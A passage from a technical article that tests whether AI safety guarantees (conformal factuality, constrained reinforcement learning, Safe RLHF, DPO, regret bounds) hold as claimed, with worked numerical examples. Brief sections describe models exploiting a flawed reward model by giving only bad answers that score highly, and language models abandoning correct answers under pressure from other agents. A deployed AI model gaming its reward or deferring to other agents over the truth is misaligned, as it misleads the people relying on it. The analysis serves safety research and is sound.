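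One mathematics problem was to calculate i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 took the middle term to be i and answered 3i, but the middle term is −i, so the answer is i. The program deleted the wrong step and the final answer, which left a true but unfinished calculation. This is better than a confident wrong answer, but the reader still has to work out the middle term.

A text without false claims can also be harmful. If the program deletes a warning that a drug is dangerous in pregnancy but keeps the sentence that says the drug works, the remaining text is true but misleading. This fails the second of the five checks, whether the property matches the harm. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) describes Mohri and Hashimoto's scoring as "independent" because it judges each claim separately. That suits a list of facts better than a chain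 of reasoning, where a step may depend on one that the program has deleted. The people who checked the claims also accepted subjective statements as "factual".

The losses can be far greater with weaker models. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) applied the method to long answers by two open models, Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B, with a target of 80%. The method removed between 79% and 90% of the claims in each of eight topics, and more than 80% of the correct claims overall. About four or five claims per answer remained.

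Mohri and Hashimoto state the main limitations clearly, including that factuality for any one subject or user may differ a lot from the target. Their title is a mild overstatement, because non-specialists may not know that "conformal" implies an average over exchangeable cases and may take a "factuality guarantee" to be a promise about the answer in front of them.

### Repairs for uneven coverage

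To make coverage more even across topics, Rubashevskii and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the text of a prompt, how strict its threshold should be. They divided each claim's score by this prediction, then used separate data to calibrate one threshold for the rescaled scores. The table shows, for five of the eight topics, the share of Gemma's answers that contained no false claim. The target was 80%.

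| Topic | One threshold for all topics | Adaptive method | One threshold per topic | Claims removed by adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 80% | 89% |
| Events | 74% | 78% | 79% | 81% |
| Biographies | 75% | 80% | 80% | 83% |
| Landmarks | 80% | 79% | 81% | 79% |
| Movies | 88% | 80% | 80% | 81% |

The adaptive method did nearly as well as separate thresholds, without requiring prompts to be labeled by topic. It removed about as many claims overall as the original method, but more of them came from topics where the original had let too many errors through. Its results also varied more across random splits of the data.

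The theorem still guarantees only the overall 80% coverage, which holds however bad the network's predictions are. Experiments found that coverage was more even across topics, but this could fail for a topic that nobody tested. GPT-4o decided which claims counted as true, so the guarantee is strictly about what GPT-4o accepts. Its judgements mostly agreed with people's on a sample of 40 claims.

Other methods do give guarantees for groups. In 2024, John Cherian and colleagues extended conformal factuality to cover different subgroups of prompts, according to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026). When Rubashevskii and colleagues tried that method on Gemma's answers, it reached 81% to 83% in every topic, slightly above the target, but removed 85% to 93% of the claims.

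*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) varies the threshold with an estimate of how hard a prompt is. The method returns a set of complete answers that should include at least one correct answer. In a simulation with a 90% target, the sets from a single threshold included a correct answer for 90% of prompts overall, but for only 57% in the worst of ten difficulty groups. Varying the threshold raised the worst group to 89% and made the sets slightly smaller, because easy prompts no longer got unnecessary answers.

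The guarantee covers groups that developers can define with their chosen features, such as estimated difficulty. If answers to prompts about rare diseases are wrong for a reason those features don't capture, the theorem doesn't bound the error rate on those prompts.

Ye and colleagues also tested, on real questions, a version that cuts each set short after its best-scoring answer. On trivia questions, it reached only 76% against a target of 80%. The theorem is about the full set, so the shortened version fails the fourth check, which is whether the method that runs is the one the theorem covers. A version that kept the full set and added a safety margin reached 80%, but its sets averaged 1.7 answers instead of 1.2.

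### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

All these methods assume exchangeability, so the first check, whether the model matches reality, is whether new cases resemble the old ones. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a program that predicts diseases from scans. Its developers calibrate on equal numbers of infants and adults, but only 5% of the patients who later use it are infants. If nothing else has changed, they can correct for this by weighting each infant in the calibration set by 0.1 and each adult by 1.9.

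Usually nobody knows exactly what has changed, and even small changes can weaken the guarantee a lot. Suppose that every event's probability differs by at most 5 percentage points between the new case and each calibration case. With 99 equally weighted calibration cases and a 90% target, Angelopoulos and Bates's bound then guarantees only about 80% coverage.

Weights don't help if the model starts answering the same questions differently. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (September 2026) showed how this can happen to language models that read other agents' answers before giving their own. They calibrated four small open models on science questions and on questions that invite common misconceptions, with each model answering alone. They then asked questions again after an invented conversation in which the other agents all gave the same wrong answer, all gave the right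 answer, or disagreed.

With a 90% target, coverage was 90% when the models answered alone, fell to 74% when the other agents were all wrong, and rose to about 94% in the other two conditions. In the example with a threshold of 0.20, a model might give the right option a probability of 0.45 when alone but only 0.10 after reading the conversation, which would drop it from the set. In a wider test with six models and seven types of task, coverage fell to about 70%.

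Hu and Su also combined the four models into one predictor by averaging their probabilities. When the other agents were all wrong, the predictor's overall coverage fell from 90% to 76%, but in one group of questions where its confidence was low, coverage fell from 87% to 47%. Coverage in that group was close to the target without the other agents, so the usual variation between groups under a marginal guarantee doesn't explain the drop.

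This matters for systems that follow the common rule of acting if the set contains one answer and asking a person if it contains more. Hu and Su looked at questions where the other agents changed the combined predictor's preferred answer from right to wrong. In 12% of these, the set contained only the wrong answer, so a system following the rule would have acted on it. For the largest model they tested, with 32 billion parameters, the figure was 71%.

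Stricter targets seem to reduce the loss of coverage. With a 95% target, coverage fell only to about 86%, and with a 99% target it didn't fall noticeably. But the 99% sets contain almost every option, so they are nearly vacuous and can hardly miss the correct answer. Another way of building the sets appeared to maintain coverage under the pressure even at 90%, but only because its sets contained all four options almost every time.

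Recalibrating on answers the models gave under the same pressure restored coverage to 90%. But the average prediction set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, and the share of questions on which the system could act without a person fell from 45% to 4%. To recalibrate this way, developers also have to know in advance what kind of conversation to expect.

Hu and Su agree that conformal prediction provides the coverage it guarantees when its assumption holds, so their title is slightly misleading about the theorem. The models they tested were small and are now old, so the experiment doesn't show how readily the current leading models would change their answers after seeing other agents' answers. It does show that developers can't judge this from a model's confidence beforehand. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B initially gave correct answers nearly the same average probability. After they saw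 the other agents' answers, coverage was 61% for Qwen and 90% for Gemma, even with a separate threshold for each model. How often a model changed its answer better predicted how far its coverage would fall.

### Testing for violated exchangeability

A program can also check each new question before relying on the guarantee. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *SConU* that error rates sometimes exceeded their limits even within a single subject, such as health or economics, and did so more seriously when the calibration questions came from a different subject. Their program therefore compares the model's uncertainty about a new question with its uncertainty about the calibration questions. Suppose the model was at least as uncertain about only two of 99 calibration questions as it is about the new one. The program adds one to both numbers and gets 3/100, or 0.03. If the developer has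 set a cutoff of 0.05, the program declines to answer because 0.03 is below it.

When exchangeability holds, this rule rejects at most 5% of questions. The theorem limits these false alarms, but not how many unusual questions get through. The test also measures only uncertainty, so it may miss a change that makes the model more confident. If other agents have convinced the model of a wrong answer, its uncertainty may be lower than usual, and the program would let the answer through.

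## Constraints that hold in expectation

Conformal methods limit an average error rate after training. Developers can also limit average harm during training with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize reward. Such a limit still allows occasional extreme violations, as the average speed limit does for the warehouse robot.

### A budget for costs

Researchers usually state the problem as a constrained Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward and a cost for every step, and a budget d. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

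E[C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + …] ≤ d

Here C₀, C₁, … are the costs at successive steps, and E is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The discount factor γ is a number below 1 that gives later costs less weight. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 300 counts about 5% as much as one at the start.

Suppose one robot has a cost of 0.1 in every episode, from small scrapes. Another has no cost in 999 out of 1,000 episodes and a cost of 100 in the remaining one, when it hits somebody. Both have an expected cost of 0.1, so if one meets a limit on expected cost, the other does too. The average cost over the worst 1% of episodes is 0.1 for the first robot and 10 for the second.

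The constraint still limits how often large costs can occur. If costs are never negative and the average undiscounted cost per episode is at most 0.1, a cost of 100 or more can occur in at most one episode per 1,000, because a higher rate would push the average above 0.1. That rate may be acceptable for gearbox wear, but not for injuries.

### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to train under a budget is the Lagrangian method, which turns the constraint into an adjustable penalty. The system maximises

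reward − λ × (cost − d)

where λ is the price of a unit of cost. After each round of training, the program raises λ if the average cost was over budget and lowers it if the cost was under budget, though never below zero.

Suppose a delivery robot can drive fast, for a reward of 100 and a cost of 40 per episode, or carefully, for a reward of 70 and a cost of 10. If the penalty is λ times the cost, fast driving is better when λ is below 1, careful driving is better when λ is above 1, and the two are equally good at λ = 1. With a budget of 25, the best mixture is to drive fast in half of all episodes, which gives an average reward of 85 and an average cost of 25. The robot then meets its budget on average but exceeds it in half of all episodes.

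During training, λ takes time to reach the right level, and until it does, the policy may far exceed its cost limit. Achiam and colleagues point out that the method's guarantee covers only the policy at convergence. In one of their experiments, a simulated four-legged robot trained with the Lagrangian method roughly kept to its limit until about the 350th round, when it learned to run and its costs rose faster than the penalty.

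### What Constrained Policy Optimization proves

Achiam and colleagues wanted a guarantee for every policy along the way. Their method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), changes the policy only a little at a time and picks each change so that a local estimate of the new cost stays within budget. They proved that the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

The number δ limits how far one update may move the policy. The number ε is the largest change in expected future cost, over all states, when the new policy rather than the old one chooses the next action.

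The permitted excess can be large enough to make the guarantee vacuous. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the excess is about 140, so with a budget of 25 the bound is about 165. If the cost per step is at most 1, no policy's discounted total can exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 anyway. With γ = 0.9 the excess falls to about 1.3, but a collision 20 steps ahead then counts only 12% as much as one now.

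The theorem also assumes that the program solves each update problem exactly. The program that Achiam and colleagues ran solves a simpler approximation, estimates its terms from samples, and has a recovery step for when it violates the constraint anyway. The guarantee therefore falls short on the fourth of the five checks, whether the program that runs is the one the theorem covers. They did prove that a more cautious update would satisfy the constraint every time, but its steps would be too small to be practical.

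In experiments, CPO did much better than the theorem guarantees, keeping average costs close to the limit for simulated robots that had to run in circles without leaving a safe zone, or collect apples while avoiding bombs. The CPO paper's abstract fairly describes the result as "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", but a later passage drops the "near". *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) goes further and credits CPO with "ensuring each policy update is safe", although it also mentions the error term.

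### What benchmarks count as safe

Safety Gymnasium, a common test in this field, is a set of simulated tasks in which robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares several methods on it, with episodes of 1,000 steps and a cost limit of 25. Two established methods, PCPO and IPO, earned high rewards but never produced a policy that met the limit. The paper's method kept to the limit better than the others, but its policy still "frequently shows constraint violations".

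*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) compares seven safe learning methods on eight tasks, using a new and much faster benchmark. No method was best on every task, and learning safe behaviour from camera images remained largely unsolved. The paper counts a policy as safe if its average cost over 128 test episodes is below 25. In the task with a speed limit, each step above the limit adds 1 to the cost, so a robot that speeds for 24 steps in every episode counts as safe.

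Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) argue that a positive budget makes no sense when any cost means a catastrophe, so *SB-TRPO* sets the budget to zero. If costs are never negative, an average of zero means the probability of any violation is zero, so in this special case a constraint on the average covers every run. But tests can't establish that an average is exactly zero. Even after 128 test episodes without a violation, the true violation rate could still be about 2%.

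Wagner and colleagues proved that an idealised version of their method converges to zero cost if the problem has finitely many states and actions and some policy achieves zero cost. They make no claim about safety during training, which they assume takes place in a simulator. That assumption is reasonable for a robot that learns only in simulation, but not for one that learns on a factory floor.

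### Safe RLHF and compensation between answers

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) uses separate models for helpfulness and harm, a reward model that scores how helpful an answer is and a cost model that scores how harmful it is. The cost is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones.

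Dai and colleagues initially wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead, using the Lagrangian method. Limiting the average was still standard in July 2026, when *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* described the method.

This change matters more for language models than for robots because a language model's answers can have negative costs. Suppose a model gives 900 harmless answers with a cost of −0.5 each and 100 harmful ones with a cost of 4 each. The average cost is (−450 + 400) / 1,000 = −0.05, so the model meets a limit of zero even though 10% of its answers are harmful. Dai and colleagues allow for a safety margin, but a stricter limit doesn't solve the problem. If the harmless answers cost −5 each, the average would be −4.1 with the same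 100 harmful answers.

The cost is also only a learned model's estimate. A cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on all their data matched people's safety labels 86% of the time on test data. Training can push a language model towards answers that such cost models score incorrectly.

Even so, the share of answers that people judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% after three rounds of training, which included searching for prompts that produced bad answers. This is good evidence about those test prompts, but it comes from the experiment and not from the constraint, which would have allowed a far higher share.

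Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, named the problem "safety compensation". They started one experiment with a model whose average cost was already below zero, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Training with a limit on average cost made the model no safer, because it already met the limit.

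Their method, RePO, counts negative costs as zero. The 900 harmless answers then contribute nothing, the 100 harmful ones contribute 400, and the average is 0.4. Harmless answers can no longer offset harmful ones, so the average can reach zero only if no answer is harmful. The table compares RePO with Safe RLHF. The last two columns are not directly comparable because GPT-4 and the cost model judged answers to different sets of prompts.

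| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Cost of zero or less | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

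The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF had an average cost far below zero, but 23% of its answers were above the limit. RePO reduced that to 8.5% and slightly raised the reward model's helpfulness score. Peng and colleagues proved that their objective is equivalent to requiring every answer to be safe, but the proof assumes an exact solution and a penalty that can grow without bound. Their program caps the penalty and learns from samples, so the theorem doesn't cover the models in the table.

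### Limits on rare and extreme costs

Several stronger constraints limit more than just the average cost. The table applies them to the robot whose cost is 100 in one episode per 1,000 and zero in the rest.

| Constraint | Example | Does the robot meet it? | What the constraint still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Mean cost at most 0.1 | Yes | Rare disasters |
| Chance | At most 1% of episodes cost more than 1 | Yes, 0.1% do | Violations of any size |
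| Tail risk | Mean of the worst 1% at most 1 | No, it is 10 | A cost of 100 once in 10,000 episodes |
| Almost sure | Cost at most 1 with probability 1 | No | Harm that the cost doesn't measure |

Chance and tail-risk constraints require knowing how often rare events happen. To be 95% confident that fewer than one episode in 1,000 breaks a limit, a developer needs about 3,000 test episodes without a violation, all drawn from the conditions the robot will face.

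*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the full distribution of a language model's costs with that of the model before safety training. Its training constraint compares the two models at every point in the ranking from best answers to worst. It adds up the improvements where the new model is better, ignores the places where it is worse, and requires a total of at least 10. This is weaker than the ideal, in which the new model is at least as good at every point. Suppose every answer used to cost 0, and now half cost −20 and half cost 30. The improvement is half of 20, or 10, so the new model passes even though its average cost has risen to 5.

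The paper acknowledges that the promised reduction in risk follows only if the ignored part shrinks to zero, and reports that it typically gets close to zero by the end of training. Developers can also give the worst answers more weight. In the experiments, a version that counted only the highest-cost answers produced 97% safe answers, as scored by the cost model, against 93% for Safe RLHF. Two of the seven versions did worse than Safe RLHF, at 92% and 88%, so the paper's statement that its models are "consistently" safer is too strong.

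### High confidence about an average

All these constraints are about true probabilities, which developers can only estimate. In 2019 Philip Thomas and colleagues proposed the Seldonian framework for algorithms that account for this uncertainty. The probability that such an algorithm returns an unacceptable model must not exceed a set limit, such as 10%, and the algorithm may return "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

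Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply this to Safe RLHF. They train a model on part of the data, measure its costs on held-out prompts, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost. They release the model only if the bound is within the limit.

The high confidence applies to the average cost, so harmless answers can still offset harmful ones. The model with 10% harmful answers has an average cost of −0.05, with a standard deviation of 1.35. On 4,000 test prompts, a typical 90% upper bound is −0.05 + 1.28 × 1.35/√4,000, or about −0.02, so the model passes because the bound is below zero.

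The proof also assumes that the average of the test costs follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when harm is rare and severe. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a cost of 100, the rest have a cost of 0, and the limit on the average is 0.05. The true average is 0.1, twice the limit. But a test on 1,000 prompts has a 37% chance of including no bad answers, and the calculated bound is then zero. The algorithm would therefore release this model at least 37% of the time, when the guarantee allows at most 10%.

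Chittepu and colleagues mention a safer formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a known range of possible costs. In this example, it would require about 4.6 million test prompts without a bad answer. Both formulas also assume that users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and the researchers warn that attackers may change how they phrase requests.

In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of 10%, the algorithm never returned a model whose average cost exceeded the limit. Thirty successes are just enough to support a failure rate below 10% with 95% confidence. In a separate comparison with one run at each of five cost limits, the new method met all five and Safe RLHF failed to meet the two strictest. The paper's title describes the guarantee accurately if readers know that "safety" means an average score from a learned model.

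### "Almost surely" safe answers

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim to keep every answer within a limit with probability 1. Their method leaves the language model unchanged and controls how it generates text. Each answer starts with a harm budget of 10. A cost model scores the text as it grows, and the program tracks the remaining budget. Costs can't be negative in the theory, so harmless text never restores the budget.

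In the theory, running out of budget carries an infinite penalty. Ji and colleagues proved that if an optimal policy exists and its expected penalty is finite, it stays within budget almost surely, because even a tiny chance of an infinite penalty would make the expected penalty infinite. That step is simple, so most of the difficulty is in showing that such a policy exists, which the proof assumes, and in finding it.

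InferenceGuard, the program that Ji and colleagues tested, doesn't find it. It replaces the infinite penalty with a large number, generates a limited number of continuations at a time, and keeps the ones that score best, sometimes using a small network to predict whether the finished answer will stay within budget. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any of the continuations it tries will be safe, and if all of them are harmful, it has no safe one to choose.

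InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of answers to safety test prompts within budget when the underlying model was Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and all of them when the model had already been through Safe RLHF. Its safety rate was the highest of the methods compared on both models. But with Alpaca-7B about 9% of answers went over budget, which is far from "almost surely" staying within it. The abstract's claim that the approach "ensures" safe answers with a probability approaching one overstates the theorem, which is about an ideal policy. For both that policy and InferenceGuard, a safe answer is one that a learned cost model scores at 10 or less.

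## Convergence, optimality and regret

Ji and colleagues' theorem describes the best possible policy, but a training program still has to find one. Convergence theorems guarantee that a training procedure approaches the best value of a stated objective, or at least a point where small changes no longer improve it. Some also give a rate, which limits the remaining error after a given number of steps.

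Suppose a program uses gradient descent to find the x that minimizes (x − 3)². Each step moves x downhill by the slope times a step size. The slope is 2(x − 3), so with a step size of 0.1, each step removes 20% of the distance to 3. From x = 13, the distance falls from 10 to about 1.1 after ten steps and 0.12 after twenty. The theorem's conditions include a limit on the step size. With a step size of 1.1, each step overshoots 3 and leaves x 20% further away.

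This function is convex, or bowl-shaped, so its slope is zero only at the bottom. The objectives used to train neural networks have many hills and valleys. For these, most theorems guarantee only convergence to a stationary point, where the slope is zero. That point could be the bottom of the lowest valley, the bottom of a much higher one, or even the top of a hill.

A convergence theorem also holds whether or not the objective is the right one. If somebody typed 3 but meant 5, the program converges to 3 just as quickly. The objective in AI training is usually a stand-in for what people want, such as a learned model's score, so a convergence theorem doesn't settle the second of the five checks, whether the property matches the harm.

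### Adam's false theorem

Developers trained GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 with Adam or a close variant. Adam is a form of gradient descent introduced by Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba. For each parameter, it divides a running average of recent slopes by the square root of a running average of their squares. A parameter with tiny slopes therefore moves about as far per step as one with large slopes. Two settings between 0 and 1, β₁ and β₂, control how much weight older slopes have in the two averages.

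Kingma and Ba's paper included a theorem that Adam's average regret per step approaches zero. Regret is the total loss over all steps minus the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) showed that the theorem is false. The original proof relied on Adam's effective step size never growing, but it can grow because a large slope soon has little effect on the running average of squared slopes.

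Their counterexample has a single number x between −1 and 1, and a loss whose slope repeats in a cycle of three, such as 3, −1, −1. The slopes add up to 1, so the best choice is x = −1. Gradient descent reaches it because it moves three units left and two units right in every cycle. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1, Adam divides the slope of 3 by about 2.9, but the slopes of −1 by only about 1.3 and 1.0. In each cycle it therefore moves about 1.05 units left, then 0.76 and 0.97 units right, and it ends up at x = 1, the worst point in the range.

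Reddi and colleagues proposed a corrected method, AMSGrad, which keeps the largest average so far, and proved a regret bound for it. Adam still seems to be more widely used, according to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026). Reddi and colleagues' counterexample covered only settings with β₁ below the square root of β₂, which include the usual ones for language models (0.9 and 0.95). Heilman and Mohanty found a failing example for every fixed pair of settings, and for several related methods, including AdamW and Muon.

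*Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains why Adam works despite the counterexamples. In those, the mathematician picks a problem to defeat settings that are already fixed, whereas engineers start with a problem and tune the settings to it. Zhang and colleagues proved that for a fixed problem of a certain kind, Adam converges if β₂ is high enough and β₁ is below the square root of β₂. The β₂ required depends on the problem and is higher for smaller batches of training data. Even then, Adam converges only to stationary points or, with noisy data, to somewhere near them.

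The original theorem evidently contributed very little to Adam's reliability. Even a correct proof would have covered only convex objectives and shrinking step sizes, not the neural networks people were training. Engineers trusted Adam because it worked in experiments, and they kept using it after the proof was shown to be wrong. The counterexample has been more useful because it identified a specific way for Adam to fail, in which the influence of rare but informative gradients fades too quickly. Zhang and colleagues' analysis led to practical advice, which is to raise β₂ when training goes badly.

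### Direct Preference Optimization

Theorems about alignment training usually concern RLHF, which relies on people's comparisons of answers. Most of them assume the Bradley-Terry model of how people choose. It gives each answer a hidden reward r, and the probability that a person prefers answer B to answer A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_B − r_A))

If the rewards are equal, people choose B half the time. They choose B 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3.

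RLHF maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, in units called nats, and a larger β penalises moving more. The best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r/β), where r is its reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the starting model gives A 80% of the time and B 20%, the rewards are 0 for A and 1 for B, and β is 1. Multiplying B's share by 2.72 gives a ratio of 0.80 to 0.54, so the best policy gives A about 60% of the time and B 40%.

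*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reverses this formula to calculate rewards from probabilities. B's probability has been multiplied by 2.02 and A's by 0.74. The logarithm of 2.02/0.74 is 1, which is the difference between the rewards. A program can therefore adjust a language model until the rewards implied by its probabilities fit people's choices. This method, DPO, needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under what they call mild assumptions, for every possible set of Bradley-Terry preferences there is a language model that matches it. The best policy for DPO is then also the best policy for RLHF.

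The theorem guarantees that the two methods have the same optimum, but that optimum may be poor. In the example, people prefer B 73% of the time, yet the optimum for both methods is a model that answers A 60% of the time. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, draw attention to such cases, which arise when the starting model strongly favours the worse answer. They conclude that the two methods are no longer equivalent there. That seems wrong, since the example is one of these cases and both methods have the same optimum in it. To fix the problem, they add a constraint that favours the preferred answer, and their title calls the result "provable alignment". This overstates the result, because the proof still assumes that people choose by the Bradley-Terry formula.

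*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) identifies a more serious gap. The equivalence assumes a model that can give any probability to any answer, but real models have far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and answers. In the paper's example, three answers have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single parameter, θ, gives them probabilities in the ratio e^θ : e^−θ : 1. Raising θ therefore favours the answer worth 2 at the expense of the best one.

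Suppose θ starts at 0, β is 1, and nearly all the comparisons are between the answers worth 2 and 1. DPO fits those comparisons by raising θ to about 1. This lowers the best answer's probability from 33% to 9% and the average reward from 2 to about 1.85. RLHF with an accurate reward model would have lowered θ instead. DPO fails here even with unlimited data from people whose choices follow Bradley-Terry exactly. The theorem fails the fourth check because its proof assumes an unrestricted model, which is not what developers train. Rafailov and colleagues' abstract, which describes DPO as solving "the standard RLHF problem", mentions neither this assumption nor Bradley-Terry.

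### People who don't follow the formula

Bradley-Terry requires a single ranking of answers, but a group of people may not have one. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) illustrates this with three people, each of whom has consistent preferences. One ranks three answers A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a single person can also have cyclic preferences if different qualities decide different comparisons.

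Even without cycles, pooling people's choices loses information about how much they care. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students. If this information makes an answer 1 unit less useful to 80% of users and 20 units more useful to the other 20%, including it raises average usefulness by 3.2 units. But users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to score the answer that includes it lower.

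Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, in general, a reward learned from unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs ranks answers by how often they win against the alternatives, which is a voting rule called the Borda count. As with other voting rules, people can gain by misreporting their preferences.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the best average usefulness that any permitted policy could achieve with what a training method achieves, assuming that each user follows Bradley-Terry but that users have different rewards. For RLHF and DPO, the worst-case ratio grows exponentially with how sharply people's choices depend on usefulness, and it can be unlimited, depending on which pairs people compare. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time against those of any other permitted policy. Its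 ratio is never more than about half the sharpness. If the sharpness is 10, so that people notice a 0.3 difference on a scale from 0 to 1 about 95% of the time, users get at least about a fifth of the best possible average. That is a weak guarantee, but no method can guarantee much more with only one comparison per person.

### Reward models that are accurate on average

Now suppose that people do follow Bradley-Terry and the reward model is nearly perfect. The starting language model gives ordinary answers, worth 0.99, with probability 0.999, and bad answers, worth 0, with probability 0.001. The reward model scores the ordinary answers correctly but scores the bad ones at 1, so its average error is 0.001.

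A language model that maximises the score will give only bad answers, because they score 1 and good answers score 0.99. It loses nearly a full unit of reward per answer, about 1,000 times the average error, yet its KL divergence from the starting model is only ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al.) makes the general point that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

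A KL penalty prevents the move only if its weight β is large enough relative to the apparent gain. In this example the apparent gain is only 0.01, so the penalty easily prevents the move. If ordinary answers were worth 0.5 instead, the apparent gain would be 0.5, and the best policy under the penalty would give bad answers 13% of the time with β = 0.1 and 96% of the time with β = 0.05.

More data doesn't necessarily help either. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, proved that the learned reward approaches the true one as the number of comparisons n grows, with an error of order 1/√n. But their measure of error gives little weight to answers that rarely appear in the data. For any n, they construct a case where a policy that always picks the answer with the highest learned reward earns, on average, at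 least 0.1 less true reward than the best policy. A pessimistic version, which lowers the scores of answers with little data, gets close to the best policy if the data cover that policy's answers well enough.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, extended this idea to general language models. They measure how badly the data cover a policy by its average ratio of new to starting probability. For the policy that gives only bad answers, this ratio is 1/0.001 = 1,000, while the KL divergence is only 6.9. A penalty on the ratio therefore discourages such moves much more strongly. Their method changes one line of DPO, and they proved that its shortfall from any comparison policy is at most roughly

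V e^(2R) √(C log(N/δ) / n)

Here R is the range of the true rewards, V is the range of rewards the model can imply (at least R), C is the coverage ratio of the comparison policy, N is the number of candidate models and δ is the permitted chance of failure.

Suppose that R = V = 3, which means people prefer the best answer to the worst 95% of the time, and that C = 10, δ = 0.1 and there are 2,200 candidate models. If the unstated constant is 1, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 takes about 15 billion comparisons. A neural network has vastly more than 2,200 possible settings. The theorem is useful for showing which penalty to prefer, but it can't certify a model trained on a realistic amount of data. The abstract's claim that the method "provably alleviates overoptimization" is fair, but the title makes a stronger claim, alignment "without Overoptimization".

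*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the exponential factor for programs that can request new comparisons during training. It describes the earlier bounds as "vacuous" once rewards vary even moderately. Comparing strong answers with a weak one barely distinguishes them, because they nearly always win. Against an answer with a reward of 0, an answer worth 8 loses about once in 3,000 comparisons and one worth 10 about once in 22,000. Compared directly, the better one wins 88% of the time. The program in the paper therefore compares against better and better answers as training proceeds. The new bound grows only polynomially with the range of rewards, though it still assumes Bradley-Terry. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) proves similar bounds for training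 with a limit on average cost.

### Regret and irreversible mistakes

Other safety theorems limit the regret of an agent that learns while it acts. Regret here is the total reward the agent loses compared with a benchmark, such as the best policy. Researchers call an algorithm "no-regret" if its average regret per step approaches zero. The name is misleading because the total can keep growing. A common kind of bound grows with the square root of the number of steps. Over a million steps, it might allow a total regret of 1,000, which averages 0.001 per step but could consist of a thousand losses of one unit each. Over 100 million steps, the average falls to 0.0001, while the number of one-unit losses allowed rises to 10,000.

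This guarantee is excellent if a loss of one unit means a late parcel, but terrible if it means a death. The bound also doesn't specify when the losses happen, so all thousand could come in the first thousand steps.

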